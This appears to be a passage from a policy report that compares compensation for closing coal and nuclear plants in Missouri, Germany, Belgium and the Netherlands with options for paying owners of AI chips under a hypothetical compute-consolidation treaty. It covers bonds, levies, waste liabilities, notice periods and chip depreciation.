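The bonds put almost the entire loss on customers. Ameren recovered most of what it requested and can ask again for some of the rejected costs in later cases. It mainly lost the profit it would have earned on Rush Island until 2039, and it can replace some of that by investing the bond proceeds in new plants that earn a return. Ameren Missouri (2025) reports that it allocated proceeds to projects including a 200-megawatt solar farm that entered service in 2024. According to St. Louis Public Radio (2023), the law was meant to help utilities add renewable energy. But customers now pay for the new plants as well as the old one.

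Utilities also have less reason to avoid bad decisions if a company can break pollution law, fight the case for a decade and still recover its full investment. Ameren has already received its payment, while any further consequences are less certain. The Missouri commission could still reduce Ameren's other revenue if it later finds that customers were harmed, and the federal court had not yet decided on further remedies when the commission ruled.

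But refusing to pay can be expensive for customers too. If Ameren had expected to lose its investment in Rush Island, it might have preferred to install scrubbers for around $811 million and earn a return on them. Ameren estimated that this would have cost customers $1.45 billion more than closing the plant. The bonds cost customers roughly $220 million more than the advocate's method would have. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only one is a present value, but the gap is large. We don't know that Ameren would have chosen scrubbers. It asked to close the plant a few months after the bond law took effect, but it had also just lost its appeal.

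A compromise would be to pay the owner enough to make closing attractive but deduct something for its misconduct. Regulators would have to make the deduction before the bond sale or take the money from the utility's other revenue afterward, because they cannot change the customer charge once the bonds are sold.

### A levy on permitted computing

A government could pay chip owners in the same way, though none of the consolidation proposals includes such bonds. The main difficulty would be finding people who have to keep paying until the bonds are repaid. Electricity customers could not easily avoid a charge, but most have no connection to AI companies' investments and would reasonably object. A better option is a levy on the computing that an agreement still permits, collected at the monitored facilities. The operators of these facilities might gain from consolidation because it would remove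 some of their competitors.

Suppose a government buys 100,000 two-year-old H100s for $1.5 billion. It should not spread the cost over 15 years, for the same reason that the Missouri commission refused to finance software that way. Five-year bonds at 5 percent would require yearly payments of $346 million. If monitored facilities held the equivalent of a million H100s and used them 70 percent of the time, a levy of 5.6 cents per chip-hour would cover the payments. The levy would add about 3 percent to a rental price of $2 an hour.

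The short life of the bonds also makes them less useful. Over five years, borrowing at 5 percent instead of 9 percent reduces the yearly payment by 10 percent, compared with 22 percent over 15 years. Legal and banking fees would offset part of the saving.

The larger problem is that computing can move more easily than a household can. If half of the permitted work moved to a country without the levy, the true-up would double the rate to 11.3 cents, which could drive out more customers and raise the rate again. To prevent this, every country in an agreement would have to charge the levy, and would probably have to extend it to AI services bought from countries outside the agreement. The levy would also have to cover companies that run their own models on their own chips, or the largest users would pay nothing. If such a company had sold chips to the government, it would be repaying some of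 the compensation it received.

Lenders would also want a promise that the state will not weaken the levy. Missouri could make that promise safely because closing a coal plant does not stop people from using electricity. Under an AI agreement, however, tighter limits could reduce the computing on which the levy is charged. A government that had promised investors a steady income might hesitate to carry out the further consolidation and shutdowns in the MIRI treaty.

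The government could reserve the right to tighten the limits and promise to cover any shortfall from its budget. But investors would then rely on the government rather than the levy, and a government with good credit could borrow the money itself without setting up a separate company. The levy would still determine who eventually repays the debt, and the government could lower it or let it lapse without breaking a promise to bondholders.

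## Transferring clean-up and waste liabilities to the state

In most of the cases so far, the owner received money. But a closed plant also leaves costs that can outlast the company that ran it, such as managing radioactive waste or restoring an open-cast mine. An owner may be willing to pay the state to take over these costs. Germany's nuclear companies paid €24.1 billion for this in 2017, about ten times what they received in 2021 for lost generation and wasted investments.

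### Germany's nuclear waste fund

German law makes the producers of radioactive waste pay for its disposal. The utilities recorded these future costs in their accounts as provisions, which are accounting entries rather than cash set aside. By 2015 the companies were in financial trouble, and Clean Energy Wire's *Securing utility payments for the nuclear clean-up* describes the worry that they might be unable to pay when the bills arrived.

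In October 2015 the government appointed a commission, the KFK, to review the financing. It delivered its final report in April 2016, and parliament turned its proposals into law. The Bundesumweltministerium (environment ministry) explains the resulting split in its cost report, *Bericht über Kosten und Finanzierung der Entsorgung bestrahlter Brennelemente und radioaktiver Abfälle* (2025).

| | Operators | State |
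|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Dismantling the plants and packaging the waste | Interim storage and final disposal |
| Money | Their own provisions, €17.7 billion at the end of 2024 | A public fund, KENFO, with €24.1 billion from the operators |
| Who pays if costs rise | The operators and their parent companies | The fund, then probably taxpayers |

The split makes sense because a company can control the cost of dismantling its own reactor but not the cost of a repository whose site parliament will choose. The state also took over the interim storage sites, so the companies no longer run facilities at the state's expense.

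Operators paid a base amount, €17.9 billion in total, to cover the calculated cost of storage and disposal, and a risk premium, €6.2 billion in total, that ended any duty to pay more later. The *Verordnung zur Änderung des Anhangs 2 des Entsorgungsfondsgesetzes* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie, 2017) lists the amounts for each plant. Obrigheim, for example, had a base amount of €305 million and a premium of 35.47 percent, or €108 million. The law let operators decline the premium, but they would then have had to top up the fund if it ran short.

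According to the Bundesregierung, which drafted the law, the premium was meant to cover the risk that costs would be higher than calculated or that interest rates would be lower than expected. The European Commission (2017) approved the transfer as proportionate state support. Critics thought the transfer let the companies off too lightly, according to *Germany approves controversial nuclear waste deal* (2016).

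The interest rate mattered as much as the premium. The government calculated the base amount at 4.58 percent a year, but the fund began with a target return of only 3.7 percent. To pay a bill of €1 billion in 50 years, a fund needs €107 million today if it earns 4.58 percent and €163 million if it earns 3.7 percent. The premium would raise the €107 million to €144 million, which is still less than €163 million. At the lower return, the premium makes up the shortfall only for bills due within about 36 years, and only if costs do not exceed the plan.

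### Whether the fund will last until the waste is buried

KENFO earned 6.2 percent in 2025 and paid the government €823 million for waste management (Hansen 2026, *Atomfonds Kenfo mit Rendite von 6,2 Prozent*). It gained 7.9 percent in the first half of 2026 and now holds about €28 billion. Since 2017 it has gained €8.8 billion and paid out €5.3 billion. The gain averages about 4 percent of the original payment a year, but returns have varied widely, with a loss of 12.2 percent in 2022.

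The economist Heinz-J. Bontrup doubts that the money will last until 2099. idw's *KENFO-Fonds* (2026), a press release about his analysis, puts the fund's results from 2017 to 2025 at €2.01 billion, against payouts of €5.2 billion. His figures come from the fund's accounts, which probably leave out most of the price gains on investments it still holds. They therefore don't show that the fund is shrinking, although those gains could still be lost.

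The costs that Germany took over from the companies are harder to judge than the returns. The ministry estimates that all nuclear clean-up until 2099 will cost about €170 billion, including dismantling and future inflation. Konrad, the repository for less radioactive waste, will cost at least €13 billion. For the most dangerous waste, the ministry says it cannot yet reliably estimate even the cost of finding a site. Lawmakers once assumed the search would cost €2 billion, but they had no project plan.

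Delays make the problem worse. The legal target for a site is 2031, but the state company in charge expects it to take until at least 2046, and a report for the regulator puts the date at 2074. Meanwhile, the waste is stored in containers licensed for 40 years, which may need replacing. *Delays and Deferrals in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Awawda and Wimmers, 2024) simulated 300,000 possible timelines and calculated how much money the fund would need to stay solvent.

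| Scenario | Yearly return needed | Extra money needed at the end of 2024 if the fund earns 3.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal timetable, disposal complete by 2080 | 5.56% | €11.3 billion |
| Delays, repository closes between 2093 and 2120 | 5.91–6.35% | €17.8–29.0 billion |
| Delays and a new central storage site, repository closes between 2120 and 2180 | 5.54–6.63% | €24.6–31.1 billion |

The fund falls short even without delays. The cost data come from a 2015 study of a repository at Gorleben, a site Germany has since ruled out, and Awawda and Wimmers think they are probably too low. But the exact results warrant caution, because raising inflation from 1.6 to 2.02 percent on the legal timetable increases the required return by almost two percentage points. If all costs rose with inflation, the return should only need to rise by about 0.4 points.

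If the fund runs short, the state can no longer ask the companies for more. Britain put £10 billion of public money into its own nuclear fund in 2020 and 2021. Switzerland keeps more of the risk with its operators by regularly updating their contributions to reflect new cost studies.

### Belgium's cap on Engie's waste costs

Belgium capped its nuclear operator's waste costs as part of a deal to keep reactors open. A 2003 law required all seven Belgian reactors to close by 2025. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running for another ten years. It needed the agreement of Engie, the French company that controlled them.

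Engie and the Belgian state completed the deal in December 2023. Engie would pay a fixed €15 billion for the waste from all its Belgian nuclear sites, in two instalments for different categories of waste, according to World Nuclear News' *Deal finalised for Belgian reactor restarts in November*. The state would put the money into a special public fund. newmobility.news' *European Commission approves lifespan extension Doel 4 and Tihange 3* (2025) reports that the money should grow to €60 billion over the coming decades. At 3.5 percent a year, that would take about 40 years if the fund paid nothing out.

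In return for the cap, Engie agreed to run the two reactors longer. The state became half-owner of the reactors and promised a price for their electricity. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Belgian State and Engie Reach an Agreement* explains that the state pays Engie the difference when the market price is below the agreed price and keeps the surplus when it is above.

This makes it hard to tell whether €15 billion was a fair price for the waste. Engie might have agreed to pay more in exchange for a better electricity price, or the reverse. Belgium also urgently needed Engie's reactors, which strengthened the company's position. The European Commission opened an investigation in July 2024, partly because it was unsure that the waste payment was proportionate. It approved a revised package in February 2025 and found the aid necessary, appropriate and proportionate, according to NucNet.

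### Mines whose owner might fail first

German lignite companies still have to restore their own mines, which means stabilizing the slopes and usually turning the pits into lakes. This takes decades. Their income from coal ends at about the time their largest restoration costs begin, so a company could go bankrupt and leave the work to the state.

Mining authorities can demand security, which is money or other assets the state can use if the operator fails. LEAG agreed with the states of Brandenburg and Saxony to build up money in separate companies for restoring its mines in eastern Germany, and to pledge that money to the states.

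Financial security that builds up over time gives the public little protection if the operator fails early. Suppose restoring a mine will cost €1 billion and its operator puts €100 million a year into a protected account for ten years. If high carbon prices bankrupt the operator after four years, the state is left with €400 million and a €600 million shortfall. Compensation can cover part of that shortfall, but only if the state pays it into the protected account. If it goes into the operator's general account, other creditors may get it first.

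A guarantee from a parent company is weaker than cash because it doesn't help if the whole group fails. German law makes the utilities' parent companies liable for dismantling the nuclear plants, which stops a group from escaping the cost by abandoning a subsidiary.

### Pricing a release

A state that takes over a liability should charge the planned cost plus a premium for the risk of an overrun. Suppose the planned cost is €100 million. The table compares charging only that amount with adding a 35 percent premium, about the German rate. All figures are present values.

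| Outcome | Probability | Cost, € million | State's result if it charges 100 | State's result if it charges 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 60% | 100 | 0 | +35 |
| Moderate overrun | 30% | 150 | −50 | −15 |
| Large overrun | 10% | 250 | −150 | −115 |
| Average | | 130 | −30 | +5 |

The state needs a premium of €30 million to break even on average. A premium of €35 million gives it a small margin, but it still loses €115 million in one case out of ten. Charging €250 million would remove that risk, but few owners would pay that much to avoid an average cost of €130 million.

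The price falls further if the owner could go bankrupt. Suppose the owner can pay no more than €150 million. A large overrun would bankrupt it and leave the state to pay the remaining €100 million, so keeping the liability costs the owner only €120 million on average. If the owner cares only about the average, it won't pay more than €120 million for a release.

At a price of €120 million, the state would lose €10 million on average, the same amount it would have lost through the owner's possible bankruptcy. A price below the expected cost therefore does not prove that the owner got a bargain. Whether the German utilities got one depends on how likely they were to fail, which nobody could measure in 2016. They have survived since then, so the protection against their bankruptcy looks less valuable in hindsight.

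### What chip owners would leave behind

AI chips leave nothing comparable to nuclear waste or an open mine. Their physical end-of-life costs are small and stop within months. The larger obligations are contracts and loans, and the hypothetical figures below illustrate the effect of these obligations.

Destroying chips means crushing or shredding them while an inspector watches and records the serial numbers. At $100 a chip, including the inspector, destroying 100,000 H100s would cost $10 million, less than 1 percent of the $1.5 billion purchase price assumed earlier for chips of that age. A government could simply pay this. If it stored the chips instead, it would pay for guards and inspections every year, but it could end that cost at any time by destroying them.

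Removing data should also be cheap. AI models and customer files are mainly on storage drives, which the owner could keep or wipe before the handover, and a chip's main memory loses its contents when the power is off. Moving customers' work to another site could take longer, but that is a relocation cost rather than a disposal cost.

Leases, power contracts and debts are private agreements, and the state does not have to take them over. A company may have rented a data center for ten years and promised to buy a minimum amount of electricity. Unless the contracts let it withdraw after a government order, it would still owe the rent and the minimum electricity payments, but would have no chips with which to earn revenue. The figures in the table are undiscounted and apply to a company that owns nothing else.

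| Millions of dollars | Nobody else takes the space or power | New tenant after two years, power resold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for 100,000 H100s | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Loan secured on the chips | −1,100 | −1,100 |
| Remaining lease, at $150 million a year | −1,200 | −300 |
| Power contract | −200 | 0 |
| Destruction and data removal | −10 | −10 |
| Left for the owner | −1,010 | 90 |

The government pays the same fair price in both cases, but the owner is insolvent in the first. The lender would normally be paid first from the sale of the chips, leaving $400 million for $1.41 billion of other claims, and the landlord would bear most of the loss.

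If the government took over the leases and loans, it would protect landlords and lenders who had knowingly taken business risks. Companies that expected consolidation would also have a reason to sign longer leases. A limited payment for leaving contracts would be safer. It could cover only contracts signed before the announcement, up to a maximum, minus whatever the landlord or power supplier recovers from new customers. In the first case, the owner would need about $1 billion of help to stay solvent, so a low maximum would not be enough. The government would have to decide whether keeping the owner solvent was worth that much.

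An owner's bankruptcy before the handover could also undermine the consolidation. A bankrupt mine owner might leave the clean-up undone, whereas a bankruptcy administrator might quickly sell chips to the highest bidder, who could move them somewhere inspectors don't know about. The MIRI treaty would require inspectors' consent for every transfer, and national law would have to apply that rule to bankruptcy sales. The government could also buy out the lender's claim on the chips early, so that a dispute among creditors wouldn't delay the handover.

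## Notice periods instead of cash, and why asset life matters

A state can also compensate an owner by giving a long notice period instead of cash. If a plant may run for ten years after the government announces its closure, the owner keeps ten years of income and the state pays nothing. The Netherlands did this with its newest coal plants, and Dutch courts accepted it. The same notice period would cover much more of a chip owner's loss, because chips lose their value faster than power plants. But the owner can also continue the activity the state wants to stop until the period ends.

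### The Dutch coal ban

The parties forming a new Dutch government agreed in October 2017 to close the country's coal plants by 2030. The resulting law, which took effect on 20 December 2019, bans using coal to generate electricity, starting on a date that depends on each plant's efficiency. RWE's Amer plant, which opened in 1993, could burn coal until the end of 2024. Uniper's MPP3 plant in the port of Rotterdam and RWE's plant at Eemshaven, both only a few years old, got until the end of 2029.

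The law offers no general compensation, but a hardship clause lets the minister pay an owner who can show that the ban hits it disproportionately hard compared with other coal plant owners.

MPP3 had cost about €1.6 billion and officially opened in 2016. Uniper and RWE accepted that the state could ban coal but argued that it had to pay them. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reports that RWE wanted €1.4 billion and that Uniper never disclosed the size of its claim. SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns on corporate power, puts it at €1 billion in *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*. The government replied that the plants were already losing money and that the companies wanted compensation for bad investments.

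### Why the courts accepted a ban without payment

The European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between the public interest and an owner's rights. When a state restricts the use of property without taking it, the lack of payment is just one factor in judging whether the burden is fair.

The District Court of The Hague dismissed the claims in November 2022. It held that the owners could have foreseen a ban if their plants did not cut emissions sharply before 2020. It also took into account the income the owners could still earn during the transition period. *Dutch court denies RWE Uniper damages for coal phase out* (Geert, 2022) adds that the judges considered uncertain profits a normal feature of energy markets.

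On 24 June 2025 the appeal court upheld the ruling on MPP3 (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). Uniper had argued that the ban amounted to expropriation because it would leave the company with a worthless building. The judges looked at the whole business instead of only the plant. Uniper has a lease of more than 79 years on a well-connected industrial site, and it praised the locations and grid connections of its coal plants in its 2022 sustainability report. The judges assumed the worst case for Uniper, that the plant would close and the interference with its property was very serious. They did not decide whether converting MPP3 to another fuel could be profitable.

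Uniper lost mainly because of what it knew in April 2009, when it made the final decision to build. A 2005 government report had warned that a new coal plant would last until about 2050 and would have to stop emitting carbon dioxide by then. In 2007 the environment minister told parliament that builders had to include the cost of capturing the gas in their financial forecasts. Uniper's predecessor wrote to the city of Rotterdam in 2008 that it expected full-scale capture at the new plant to be feasible by 2020, but it never installed the equipment. The court concluded that a professional investor should have expected the state to reduce these emissions in some way other than capture.

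This is a demanding standard, since the warnings were mostly about carbon capture and none mentioned a ban. Ministers had also welcomed new coal plants for making the energy supply more secure. One minister wrote in 2003 that an investor in a coal plant must be certain it could still run 15 years later. But the court found that the government had consistently made its support conditional on climate policy.

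The ten-year transition mattered less to the court. It gave "some weight" to the state's choice of the latest date compatible with its climate obligations. During the parliamentary debate, the minister had called the transition periods compensation in kind and had also said that the law would become a kind of expropriation if the plants had no other profitable use. The court did not consider his remarks decisive. An owner who had received no warning before investing might therefore have won despite ten years' notice.

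In a second judgment that day, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) rejected RWE's claim over Amer, initially put at €62 million. RWE had already converted the plant to burn biomass, with €2.3 billion of state support. It argued that Amer would have to close in 2027, when the government planned to end the subsidy, because the plant could no longer switch back to coal. The court blamed such a closure mainly on the end of the subsidy. It considered the interference moderate at most, since the plant's technical life would end in 2033 anyway.

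The companies had also started treaty arbitrations, with claims totalling €2.4 billion. Uniper withdrew its case at the request of the German government, which had taken over its parent company, according to SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible*. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023), a minister's letter to parliament, reports that RWE asked to end its case in October 2023, after Germany's highest civil court confirmed that EU law barred it.

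### Shorter notice, with and without payment

Vattenfall's Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to stop burning coal at the end of 2019, less than two weeks after the law took effect, and the state paid Vattenfall €52.5 million. The Amer plant was about the same age, but its owner got five years' notice and no money.

The Netherlands also promised payment for a later restriction that came at short notice. A law of 7 July 2021, cited in Tweede Kamer's *Vroegtijdige intrekking productiebeperking*, took effect less than six months later, on 1 January 2022. It limited each plant to 35 percent of its possible yearly carbon dioxide emissions, according to *Kolenstop voor het klimaat*, a publication by the environmental group Natuur & Milieu. The government introduced the limit to comply with a court order to cut emissions, and owners who suffered losses were due compensation (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The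 limit was supposed to last until the end of 2024, but the government stopped enforcing it during the 2022 gas crisis.

German owners of hard-coal plants can get neither long notice nor cash. From 2027, the Bundesnetzagentur will close the remaining plants, including small lignite ones, only by order, without compensation and with about 30 months' notice. Owners have in effect had longer warning, because the 2020 law already provided for such orders, but they cannot know exactly when their own plants will have to close.

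### How much of an asset's value notice preserves

Suppose an asset earns E a year now, and its earnings fall continuously at a rate of d a year. The owner discounts future income at a rate of r. If the asset could run indefinitely, its value today would be:

value = E ÷ (r + d)

If the state lets the owner use it for T more years, the owner keeps this share of the value:

share preserved = 1 − e^(−(r + d)T)

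For a power plant with steady earnings and a discount rate of 10 percent, r + d is 0.10. For a chip with the same discount rate and earnings that fall at an illustrative rate of 0.35 a year, r + d is 0.45.

| Notice period | Share of a plant's value preserved | Share of a chip's value preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 3% | 12% |
| 2 years | 18% | 59% |
| 30 months | 22% | 68% |
| 5 years | 39% | 89% |
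| 10 years | 63% | 99% |

On these assumptions, the ten years' notice that MPP3 received preserved 63 percent of its value. A chip owner would keep the same share with two years and three months' notice. The Dutch judges did not use such a formula, so the figures measure economic loss rather than what a court would consider fair.

The formula assumes that the owner can use the asset normally until the deadline and that the asset is worthless afterwards. The second assumption is too pessimistic for chips that only have to move to another building. The formula also assumes that earnings shrink gradually but never stop, whereas real assets wear out. If the asset's life has a fixed end date, the notice period covers a larger share of its value.

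In the earlier examples, the coal plant had 15 years of steady earnings left, while the cluster of 320 H100s had three years of declining earnings. At a discount rate of 8 percent, two years' notice would let the owners keep 21 percent of the plant's value and 80 percent of the cluster's. To cover the rest, the state would owe $407 million for the plant and $1.6 million for the cluster.

### How fast chips lose their value

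Research on Nvidia's data center chips supports the figure of 0.45, at least for work that depends on raw computing speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that speed at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Release prices doubled every 5.03 years. These trends imply that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 29 percent a year, which corresponds to a d of 0.35.

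Memory improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth, which matters most for running large models, doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Per dollar, it improved only about 7 percent a year. Chips used to run large models might therefore lose value slowly. With a d of 0.07, two years' notice would preserve 29 percent of the chips' value, about half the share in the table.

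These trends describe new chips, and an old chip's earnings also depend on demand and running costs. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run. If the rent falls by 30 percent a year and the running cost stays the same, the owner's hourly profit falls from $1.60 to 58 cents in two years. This corresponds to a d of about 0.5, so a notice period would preserve slightly more than the table shows.

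Large cloud companies assume that their equipment stays useful longer than that decline might suggest. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened the accounting life of some servers to five and a half years. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry objected that Nvidia's chips had a two-to-three-year product cycle and that the longer accounting lives made profits look too high.

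The two positions are less contradictory than they seem. If d is 0.35, a chip would still earn 17 percent of its original income after five years, so it could be worth running long after newer chips had made it a poor choice for training. Two years' notice would cover most of an owner's loss if critics are right that chips become worthless within three years, but the owner would lose more if the chips kept earning for six.

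Rental prices can change much faster than the technology. During the 2023 shortage, some cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour for an H100, but by late 2024 one rented for about $2. A new shortage could keep the value of old chips high. If earnings stayed level for two years and then fell at 0.35 a year, two years' notice would preserve 50 percent of the value instead of 59. If earnings never fell, the same notice would preserve only 18 percent, as it would for a plant.

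Consolidation could cause such a shortage by restricting the production of new chips. The owner would then lose more than the government expected when it set the deadline. A government could reduce this risk by extending the deadline if rental prices stayed high, but that would keep chips in use for longer just when owners had the strongest reason to use them.

### What can happen before the deadline

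Notice costs the state little because the harm from the delay falls on other people, as coal plants keep emitting until they close. In September 2022, CE Delft projected in *Beleid kolencentrales tot 2030* that high gas prices would lead to a lot of coal power between 2023 and 2029 unless the Dutch government introduced new limits. The ten-year transition allowed the plants to keep running this much, although their emissions would end when they closed.

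A chip owner could do much more before a deadline. At the speed MIRI assumes, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach the treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues put the training of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^24 operations, which the data center could perform in about 14 hours. In 100 days, it could complete a training run more than 800 times the limit. The resulting model would still exist after the deadline, and the owner could copy it to other machines.

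Announcing the deadline could also make owners rush to use their chips before it arrives. A coal plant cannot produce more than its capacity, but a company could move all its chips from other work to one last training run. Owners might also sell chips abroad or hide them. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through supply chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers, but some of these methods take time. If a government announced a distant deadline before it knew where the chips were, they could become harder to find.

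A sensible schedule for the MIRI treaty would register the largest clusters on day 1 and smaller ones by day 10, day 100 and year 2. These dates roughly match how long clusters of each size would need to reach the training limit. The last column of the table shows how much value the owners would keep if they also had to stop using their chips on those dates.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline | Value preserved |
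|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 12% |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 59% |

Registration takes very little from the owner, so it needs hardly any notice. But if the same dates applied to closure, the owners of the largest clusters would lose the most and get almost no notice as compensation. For 100,000 H100s worth $1.5 billion, two years' notice would preserve about $890 million of that value, while ten days' notice would preserve only about $18 million.

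The schedule also assumes that owners train models separately. Ten clusters of 100 H100s could reach the limit in 12 days if they worked together efficiently, so giving each 100 days would be too long. Slow connections between sites would make joint training harder but might not prevent it.

International competition also limits how long notice periods can be. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A two-year notice period in one country would be much longer than the gap between the two. Both governments would have reason to demand the same early deadline for large training runs, whatever they agreed about payment.

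### Monitoring first and moving later

A government could avoid much of this conflict by setting separate deadlines for training and relocation. It could register the largest clusters, ban unapproved transfers and start monitoring immediately, but let owners keep running existing models in place for another two years. Owners would immediately lose the right to train large models, but without having to find a new building or interrupt their customers' work.

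Owners would still lose some money despite the notice period. Suppose the training ban cut the 320-H100 cluster's earnings by 40 percent from the first day, and the chips had to shut down after two years. The owner would keep $3.8 million of the original $7.9 million, losing $2.5 million to the two years of reduced earnings and $1.6 million to the closure. The government could compensate the owner for either loss or both. If the chips moved to a monitored facility instead of shutting down, the owner would keep most of that $1.6 million.

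Waiting also makes relocation cheaper. The three-week interruption would cost the cluster's owner about $230,000 in the first year but only $115,000 in the third. The government could also let some owners use their old chips where they are until they wear out, and require them to install replacements in monitored facilities. Consolidation would take several years, and inspectors would have to cover many small sites in the meantime.

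The arrangement depends on monitoring that works from the start. If inspectors cannot tell whether a cluster is training a model or running one, its owner could train models undetected during a two-year notice period. Those chips would have to be moved or shut down quickly, and money would be the only way to compensate their owners.

A government could also warn buyers before it had a treaty. In the Dutch case, the warnings that mattered came before Uniper built its plant, ten years before the ban became law. Because chips have short lives, most of those in use five years from now would have been bought after a clear warning issued today. The warning would have to come from the government, since the Dutch court relied on official statements, and describe the conditions under which the state might intervene. A company that bought chips while the country's president was promoting new data centers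 and rejecting limits could argue that it had received the opposite message.

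## How closures and payments won or lost public acceptance

The Dutch courts ruled only on whether a coal ban without payment was lawful. Public acceptance depends partly on who took part in the decision and whether outsiders can check the price. Germany tried to win acceptance in advance by putting the opposing sides on one commission and asking them to agree on closure dates and payments.

### The Coal Commission

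The German government set up the Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment, usually called the Coal Commission, in June 2018. *The German Coal Commission* (Litz, Graichen and Peter, 2019) lists 31 members. Seven came from the affected regions, five from business and industry, five from science and four from the energy industry. Environmental groups and trade unions had three each, and public administration had one. The other three were members of parliament, who had no vote. Litz had advised one of the four chairs, the energy economist Barbara Praetorius.

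The final talks lasted about 21 hours and ended early on 26 January 2019, according to Clean Energy Wire. The commission adopted the report by 27 votes to one. Lechtenböhmer and Thomas (2019), of the Wuppertal Institute, a climate research institute, thought the commission had done its job well, contrary to many observers' expectations. The trade journal Mining Report's *News In Brief 02_2019* (2019) complained that everyone had united against coal, which had no representative of its own.

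The commission recommended cutting coal capacity to 30 GW by 2022 and 17 GW by 2030, as steadily as possible. The last plant would close by 2038, or by 2035 if a 2032 review found that feasible. Lignite owners would negotiate their compensation, and hard-coal owners would bid for theirs in tenders from 2023 to 2030. If the lignite talks failed by 30 June 2020, the government would impose a schedule and pay appropriate compensation. Workers would get retraining, protection against dismissal and, from age 58, early retirement without financial loss. The regions would get €40 billion over 20 years, and federal offices with 5,000 employees would move there.

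Nearly every group in the negotiations got something, which helps explain both the vote and the cost. Litz and colleagues estimated that the package would cost the federal budget €69 billion to €93 billion by 2038, including €16 billion to €32 billion to offset higher electricity prices. The table compares their estimates for three groups with what the government later committed. The figure for owners adds the lignite payments to the estimated cost of the hard-coal auctions.

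| Recipients | Estimate in 2019, € billion | Later commitment, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| Coal regions | 40 | Up to 41.1 |
| Workers | 5–7 | About 5 |
| Plant owners | 5–10 | Up to about 5.1 |

The regions were therefore promised about eight times as much as the owners. The coal industry directly employed about 32,800 people, so the regional budget comes to €1.25 million per job, though that money is meant to support whole local economies. According to Bundesregierung (2024), the budget also covers economically weak areas with hard-coal plants.

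### Where the government departed from the compromise

On 15 January 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel, four ministers and the premiers of four coal states agreed on how to carry out the coal exit. The government's press release, *Bund-/Länder-Einigung zum Kohleausstieg* (Bundesregierung, 2020), credited the commission with a consensus across society. Six days later, Praetorius, six other former members and the successor of another publicly disagreed. They wrote in *Stellungnahme der ehemaligen Mitglieder der Kommission Wachstum, Strukturwandel und Beschäftigung (KWSB)* (Praetorius, Bandt and colleagues, 2020) that the government and the states would have broken the compromise unless they corrected the plan.

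They objected most to the lignite schedule, under which few plants would close between 2023 and 2028, and many in 2028 and at the end of 2029. They calculated that lignite plants would emit about 40 million tonnes more carbon dioxide by 2030 than on the steady path. A new hard-coal plant, Datteln 4, would start up although the commission had wanted to keep new plants off the grid. RWE would also close units at its Weisweiler plant early and dig more coal at another mine, Garzweiler, where villages stood on the land to be mined.

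DGB, the German trade union federation, also criticized the bill. It told parliament that the bill partly fell short of the commission's recommendations, and that it set closures year by year but left out the renewable energy needed to replace coal. Some owners also got worse terms than the commission had proposed, because the law ended the hard-coal tenders early and replaced them with closure orders without payment.

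In a parliamentary debate quoted by Greenpeace (2020), the Green politician Oliver Krischer complained that owners, states and workers were getting billions while the government departed from the agreement only on climate protection. He left out the hard-coal owners, but the pattern he described is real. The lignite companies got contracts, and the regions and workers got laws that promised them money, while the environmental groups had only a non-binding report.

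The commission planned reviews for 2023, 2026 and 2029. Germanwatch's *Vergleich zentraler Punkte aus dem Kohlekompromiss zum Referentenentwurf des BMWi* (2019) lists their topics, which include climate protection, electricity prices and regional development. Members who wanted a faster exit valued the reviews as a chance to correct the path later. In August 2026 the economics ministry was again late with a review report because planning new gas plants was taking time, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirtschaftsministerium* (2026). RWE's separate deal to leave coal by 2030 has brought part of the exit forward.

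### What happened to the money for regions and workers

The regional money has reached the coal areas slowly. Two economic research institutes, IWH and RWI, evaluate the program for the economics ministry. IWH's *Gutachten zu Kohlemilliarden* (2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the authorities had assigned €24.8 billion to specific projects but paid out only €2.2 billion, about 5 percent of the budget. Of the €20.4 billion that the institutes break down by purpose, three-quarters is for transport links and research, and 6 percent is for education.

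Apart from a few advanced projects, the evaluators could not yet find any effects. They consider this normal for large projects and expect the transport and research spending to help growth. But they think the shrinking working-age population would be a serious problem for these regions even without the coal exit, and they recommend spending more on education and training.

Slow spending makes the promise harder to believe, though it is not necessarily wasteful, since some lignite plants will run until 2038. In February 2026 a Green member of parliament, citing the government's answer to a parliamentary question, said that only one of 29 planned rail projects, a station in Bitterfeld, was complete (dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Kaum Schienenausbau in Kohleregionen* (2026)). EU auditors found in *EU-Förderung für Kohleregionen* (2022) that earlier European aid had focused too little on the transition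 away from coal, and that labour market demand had improved people's job prospects.

The public could not easily track Germany's spending on its coal-mining regions. A database of the spending went online only in April 2026, more than five years after the program began. According to IWH's *Neue Datenbank zu Kohlemilliarden* (2026), the database shows totals for each mining region rather than individual projects.

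Older workers got a more certain benefit. The government set aside about €5 billion so that coal employees could retire at 58 without deductions. *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (von Lampe, 2024) describes a study of real employment histories by the climate research institute MCC and partners, who concluded that helping people change jobs would be much more efficient. That may be true, but for a 58-year-old a pension is more certain than a new career, so unions probably found early retirement easier to accept even though it was more expensive.

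### What surveys say about paying

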